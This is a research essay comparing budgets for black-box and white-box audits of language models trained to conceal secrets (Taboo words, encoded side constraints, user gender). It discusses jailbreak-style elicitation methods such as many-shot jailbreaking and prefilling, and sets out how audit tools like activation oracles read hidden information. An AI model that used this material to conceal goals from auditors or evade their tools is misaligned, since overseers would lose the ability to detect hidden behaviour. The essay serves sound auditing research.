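Two methods can add the same number of responses but use very different numbers of tokens. In their October 2025 study, Cywiński and colleagues tried many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant giving away secrets. Like prefilling, it added one new response per trial, but its prompt was about 8,000 tokens long, while a prefilled prompt needs a few dozen. With many-shot jailbreaking, the auditor scored 1.5 on Taboo, 18.0 on the Secret Side Constraint model and 56.1 on User Gender, not far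 above the scores from an ordinary response.

### One comparison under four budgets

For the User Gender models, one white-box method gave the auditor, Gemma 3 4B, descriptions of the 200 highest-ranked SAE features. The auditor filtered them in batches of 50 and then guessed the gender, making five calls in total. With prefilling, the same auditor read one new response in a single call.

Suppose a feature description takes 15 tokens, and for each prefilled reply the 9-billion-parameter target model processes 40 prompt tokens and writes five more. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times parameters. The table shows how many prefilled replies the auditor could get with the computation used for one set of SAE descriptions.

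| Quantity held equal | Used by the SAE descriptions | Prefilled replies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Additional responses | none | 0 |
| Reader calls | 5 | 5 |
| Computation | 3,000 tokens through a 4-billion-parameter model | about 30 |
| Text for the auditor | 3,000 tokens | 600 |

An "equal budget" could therefore mean anywhere from 0 to 600 prefilled replies. Both methods get one guess in every row, but the researchers tuned them differently, trying ten prefixes for prefilling and choosing a layer for the SAE. The table also leaves out the training of the SAE, which other researchers had already done.

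### What each method received in October 2025

On direct prompts, every white-box tool scored higher than the ordinary response in all three families, and prefilling-based methods scored even higher. The table shows the auditor's scores out of 100.

| Family | Ordinary response | Best white-box tool | Prefilled assistant reply | Prefilled user turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 1.1 | 4.1 (logit lens) | 4.3 | 7.2 |
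| Secret Side Constraint | 13.4 | 52.2 (embedding similarity) | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| User Gender | 50.5 | 87.0 (SAE descriptions) | 95.5 | 97.7 |

Embedding similarity compares an activation with the vector that the model stores for each token and lists the closest tokens.

For the last two families, the budget hardly affects the conclusion. Prefilling already does best with a single new response, so more samples could only bring its score closer to 100. The budget matters much more for Taboo, where every method usually failed and repeated attempts could make a large difference.

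Cywiński and colleagues still describe white-box techniques as the most effective for Taboo. Their scores on direct prompts don't support this, since the prefilled user turn scored 7.2 and the logit lens 4.1. The claim may date from the earlier draft, whose Taboo models were unrealistically easy to read. Equal budgets wouldn't have corrected that error, because the models caused it.

The claim does hold for standard prompts, such as requests for a hint. An auditor who read one hint named the Taboo word 42.1% of the time, and adding the logit lens's top 100 tokens raised this to 84.0%. But the researchers didn't test any black-box addition with these prompts, such as a second hint. In the May 2025 study, voting over guesses from ten hints raised the success rate from 54.5% to 80%. That study used different words and a different guessing model, so its figures aren't directly comparable with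 the 84.0%, but they suggest that a few more hints could close much of the gap.

The researchers controlled for the amount of text the auditor read. When they took the 100 tokens from the original Gemma model, which had no secret, the Taboo score fell from 42.1 to 19.4. The logit lens therefore helped because its tokens contained information about the secret, and a longer list of irrelevant tokens would have made the auditor perform worse. The black-box methods had no similar control, because the auditor never read a second ordinary response.

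Sampling more responses to the same prompt also gives black-box methods new text to work with, but it gives white-box tools no new readings. In all three families, the tools read activations at tokens that come before the reply: the markers that open the assistant's turn, the encoded instruction, or the user's first-person pronouns. A language model computes the activations at a token from that token and the ones before it, so the reply can't change these readings. Ten responses to each of the 100 prompts for a Taboo model therefore provide only 100 different readings, not 1,000. An auditor who wants more information from the logit lens has to use new prompts, just as with greedy decoding.

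The number of auditor calls differed most for the Secret Side Constraint model. The small auditor couldn't reconstruct an instruction from the white-box output in one step, so the researchers had it work through the encoded string token by token. At each position, it judged whether the evidence pointed to a real word, guessed some words, and removed those related to the question or the reply. A final call assembled the instruction. For a 25-token string, this takes up to 76 calls, while the auditor that saw only the ordinary response made its five guesses in one call.

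The researchers also tuned the methods unevenly. They searched for good prefixes and user turns but used only one many-shot prompt. In preliminary tests on the Secret Side Constraint model, a many-shot prompt with examples of decoded Base64 worked better. They left it out because it assumed that the auditor already knew how to encode and decode such instructions. That was reasonable, but the weak many-shot scores partly reflect how little the researchers adapted the method.

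### Activation oracles and their baselines

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues insert the target's activations into the oracle's processing and ask it, for example, what the secret word is. Their oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool, and scored 59 on the Secret Side Constraint model, compared with 52.

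Karvonen and colleagues reused the October 2025 scores for the earlier methods, so the black-box methods still had one new response each. The earlier tools passed their output to a small auditor model, while an oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under audit, with 9 billion parameters for Taboo and 70 billion for the Secret Side Constraint model. Some of the gain may come from using a larger model to interpret the information. They also describe the Taboo family as 20 models, while the October scores average over three, so the 21% and the 4% may not refer to the same words.

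In other respects the oracle's setup was simpler. The oracle answered a single question, while the earlier tools used pipelines of one to four steps that the researchers had adjusted by hand for each family. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each family and used whichever did better on validation prompts.

White-box tools can also use a sampling budget, since an auditor can sample an oracle repeatedly. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) drew 20 answers from an oracle about the same activations, took the most frequent one, and used its share of the answers as a measure of confidence. They tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle, or 6,000 combinations per oracle. When the oracles answered in free text, this share was the best-calibrated measure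 of confidence, meaning it came closest to how often the answers were right.

In one example, an oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue", though 75% of its answers agreed with the right one and only 10% with the wrong one. Measuring this agreement takes more than one response, whether from an oracle or a black-box method. If researchers let the oracle answer 20 times, they should also give the black-box method at least 20 responses and a vote.

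Torrielli and colleagues also gave the oracle the list of 20 possible words and had it score each one. This "forced choice" was more accurate than free text on every oracle, and more than twice as accurate on some. In free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right word, but they aren't on the list. The list itself helps, since a random guess from it is right 5% of the time. A black-box auditor should therefore get the same list. If the operator reveals token probabilities, the auditor could score each word by its probability after a prefilled opening.

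Even the free-text scores relied partly on the list. The researchers took the first of the 20 candidate words to appear in each answer as the oracle's guess, even if other words came before it. An auditor without the list would have to find the guess another way.

The choice of layer can matter more than either of these improvements. One oracle's accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the target model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. Torrielli and colleagues found the better layer by testing all three depths the oracle was trained on. A comparison that allows this search should also let a black-box method try several temperatures and prefixes.

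Some white-box tools also need many responses from the target before they produce anything useful. Minder and colleagues developed one in 2025 that compares the activations of a fine-tuned model with those of the original. It adds the difference back into the model to exaggerate what fine-tuning changed, and it works best when the addition is strong enough to make the text almost incoherent. Karvonen and colleagues report that finding the right strength takes about 100 responses. A comparison that allows a black-box method only one response therefore gives this tool a much larger budget.

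Karvonen and colleagues used this tool as a baseline in a test where an agent had to work out what a model had been fine-tuned on, such as risky financial advice. With either the tool or an oracle, the agent scored about 2 out of 5, slightly better than with black-box methods. Letting the agent continue for several turns didn't improve its score, which suggests that a larger budget helps little if the agent has no better questions to ask.

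### What the *AuditBench* agent pays for

The investigator agent in *AuditBench* stops after writing 25,000 tokens. This limit covers its reasoning and tool calls but not the text the tools return, so a short call can give the agent a lot of evidence.

| Tool | What the agent can get from it | Can the agent direct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | one response per message | yes |
| Black-box tools with varied prompts | 20 or 100 responses per call, up to 128 tokens each | yes, with a hint |
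| Petri | 50 summaries, chosen from about 318 conversations | no |
| SAE | features from 50 generic prompts | no |
| Logit lens | likely tokens from 50 generic prompts | no |
| Activation oracle | five answers per token position in 50 generic prompts | no |

One large batch of varied prompts can return 12,800 tokens of the target's text. Two such batches return more text than the agent may write in the whole investigation, and none of it counts toward the agent's limit. If the 50 prompts average 30 tokens each, the oracle gives 7,500 answers before any filtering.

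The agent can't direct the oracle, SAE or logit lens, which always analyse the same 50 prompts. An agent that suspects a bias about AI regulation can request 100 responses on that subject, but not SAE features for a prompt about it. The black-box tools with varied prompts therefore let the agent choose what to investigate, as well as giving it more output, and both advantages may have contributed to their higher success rates.

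Tuning favoured the white-box tools. The researchers tested 11 thresholds for filtering SAE features, 15 for the logit lens and nine strengths for steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations. They ran these tests on 12 models with known behaviours, which also seem to count towards the final averages, since the averages cover all 14 behaviours. White-box tools still did worse than the best black-box ones, so uneven tuning can't explain that result. The tuning does suggest that an auditor without practice models would get less out of the white-box tools.

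The Petri results suggest that the number of responses shouldn't be the main thing to match. Petri's conversations could last up to 15 turns, so the researchers may have drawn as many as 4,770 responses from each model before the agent started. Yet the summaries slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

*AuditBench* also includes a simpler test with a more even budget. For each of prompting, prefilling, text completion and user persona sampling, the researchers drew 50 responses at temperature 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 then read all 50 together and made ten guesses. This gives the black-box methods the same number of responses and pools the evidence, which the October 2025 study didn't do. The test still wasn't equal between black-box and white-box methods, because the SAE, oracle and logit lens had only one prompt, "What is your goal?"

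Tools that did well in this test didn't always help the agent. Matching the amount of evidence therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if the agent can use one kind of evidence but not the other.

### Separating the budget from the method

When researchers change a method and its budget at the same time, they can't tell which change produced the gain unless they have results for both methods at both budgets. Casademunt and colleagues' work on censored Chinese models provides all four results. For Qwen3-32B, moving from one ordinary response to ten pooled plain-text continuations raised the share of known facts stated by 40.2 points. Increasing the budget first adds 23.9 points, and then switching to plain-text continuations adds 16.3. Switching first adds 8.6 points, and then increasing the budget adds 31.6. The gain from switching methods therefore depends on the budget, and is nearly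 twice as large with ten responses as with one.

Cywiński and colleagues used only the smaller budget for the black-box methods on direct prompts. *AuditBench* changed both the method and the budget when it replaced plain tools with varied-prompt ones. The published results don't let us separate the effect of the method from the effect of the budget in either case.

### Which budget to match

Matching computation makes the most sense for a developer who has full access to a model and must decide how to use the available processors. This is difficult because the computation needed for one-off work, such as training an oracle, depends on how many models the developer audits. Karvonen and colleagues needed ten hours on one Nvidia H100 processor to train an oracle for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B.

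Suppose an H100 generates 2,000 tokens per second from an 8-billion-parameter model. In ten hours it produces 72 million tokens, or 1.2 million responses of 60 tokens each. In an audit of a single model, that many responses would have a 95% chance of revealing a secret that appears in 1 in 400,000 responses on average. But an oracle trained on the original model also works on fine-tuned versions of it. If the developer audits 1,000 versions, training the oracle takes only as much compute per version as generating 1,200 responses, so it may be sensible.

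Matching budgets by computation also gives every token the same weight, although an auditor may find it much harder to read 100,000 responses than to generate them. The budget should include the work of reading, whether a person or a model does it.

Another position is that comparisons should match what a real auditor can access. An external auditor usually can't read activations, so a comparison between the logit lens and prefilling doesn't help them choose. They need to know which black-box method works best within their request limits, and whether it still works if the service doesn't allow prefilling.

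This position leaves out the people who decide whether to give auditors more access, who need to know how much white-box tools add to the best black-box audit already possible. If researchers allow black-box methods only one response when a real auditor could easily draw 1,000, they may overstate the benefit of access. They may also understate it if they limit white-box tools to 50 generic prompts.

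Reporting success as a curve over the budget lets a developer look up the result for the computation they can use, and an external auditor look up the result for the number of requests they are allowed. The curve also shows whether the better method changes as the budget grows. A white-box tool that wins with one prompt may lose to 100 pooled responses. If the black-box curve stays flat instead, that would be much stronger evidence for white-box access than a low black-box score at a single response.

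Curves take more work, and researchers still have to choose the horizontal axis. For black-box methods, the number of responses seems the best default, because anyone can count them and most services limit or charge for them. The closest equivalent for white-box tools is the number of different prompts whose activations the tool reads. Researchers should also report tokens, computation and one-time setup, so that readers who care about a different budget can convert the results.

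### A protocol for the Taboo models

Taboo is the best family for such a test, because its secrets have a single right answer and no method came close to solving it on direct prompts. Three words are too few, so a better experiment would train 60 models, each on a different common noun, again with unrelated chat mixed into the training data. Ten models would be used for tuning and 50 for the test. Torrielli and colleagues found that five labelled words were enough to tune an oracle's sampling temperature, so ten should be enough to tune a few settings per method.

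The researchers would then collect 1,000 responses or readings per model with each of these methods:

1. One direct demand for the word, repeated at temperature 1.
2. One hundred different direct demands, with ten responses to each at temperature 1.
3. The same demands at the temperature that works best on the tuning models.
4. Ten prefixes at temperature 1, half of them with a request for the word in another language.
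5. Ten openings for the user's turn, also at temperature 1.
6. Requests for hints.
7. The logit lens, applied to 1,000 different prompts.
8. An activation oracle, which answers one question about each of the same 1,000 prompts.

Comparing the first two methods shows what variation in wording adds, and comparing the second and third shows what temperature adds. Hints should have a separate curve, because guessing a word from clues the model gives when asked is a different task from getting it to disclose the word. Half of the 1,000 prompts for the white-box tools should ask for hints and half should demand the word, with results reported separately.

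Each method should get the same tuning effort, for example ten settings with 100 responses per tuning model. The researchers should tune separately for small and large budgets, because the best temperature for one response may not be the best for 1,000. They can avoid rerunning the test at each budget by drawing random groups of 1, 10 and 100 from the 1,000 responses, with the same mix of prompts, and averaging the results.

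All methods should also use the same procedure to reach a guess. For each candidate word, a program counts how many responses or readings contain it and compares this with the count for reference models trained on other words. The ten tuning models can serve as the reference models. The program should count translations together with the English word, because training may have suppressed the secret word itself. It then sends the ten highest-scoring candidates, each with a short excerpt from the evidence, to one capable reader model, which makes a single guess. The reader therefore sees about the same amount of text whether the evidence is 1,000 responses or one list from the logit lens.

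The researchers should report two curves for each method: the percentage of models for which the single guess is right, and the percentage for which the word appears anywhere in the evidence. Only someone with the answer key can check the second. If the word often appears but the guess is usually wrong, the method needs a better selector, whereas if the word rarely appears, it needs better prompts or more responses. To control for chance mentions, the researchers should also count how often models trained on other words produce the same word.

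An agent that adapts its questions bases later ones on earlier replies, so a random group of its replies wouldn't represent a shorter investigation. The researchers would have to run the agent separately from the start with limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 replies, and count every reply in a conversation towards the limit.

Evaluators should compare methods word by word, because responses from the same model aren't independent tests of a method. If two methods give different results on 20 of the 50 words, one has to do better on at least 15 of those 20 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With only 15 test words, even a fairly large difference could easily be due to chance.

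The sampling would take little compute. The six black-box methods need 300,000 responses for the 50 test models, or about 18 million tokens if responses average 60 tokens. One processor generating 2,000 tokens per second would finish in two and a half hours. Publishing all the responses and readings would let other researchers test new selectors on the same evidence without sampling again.
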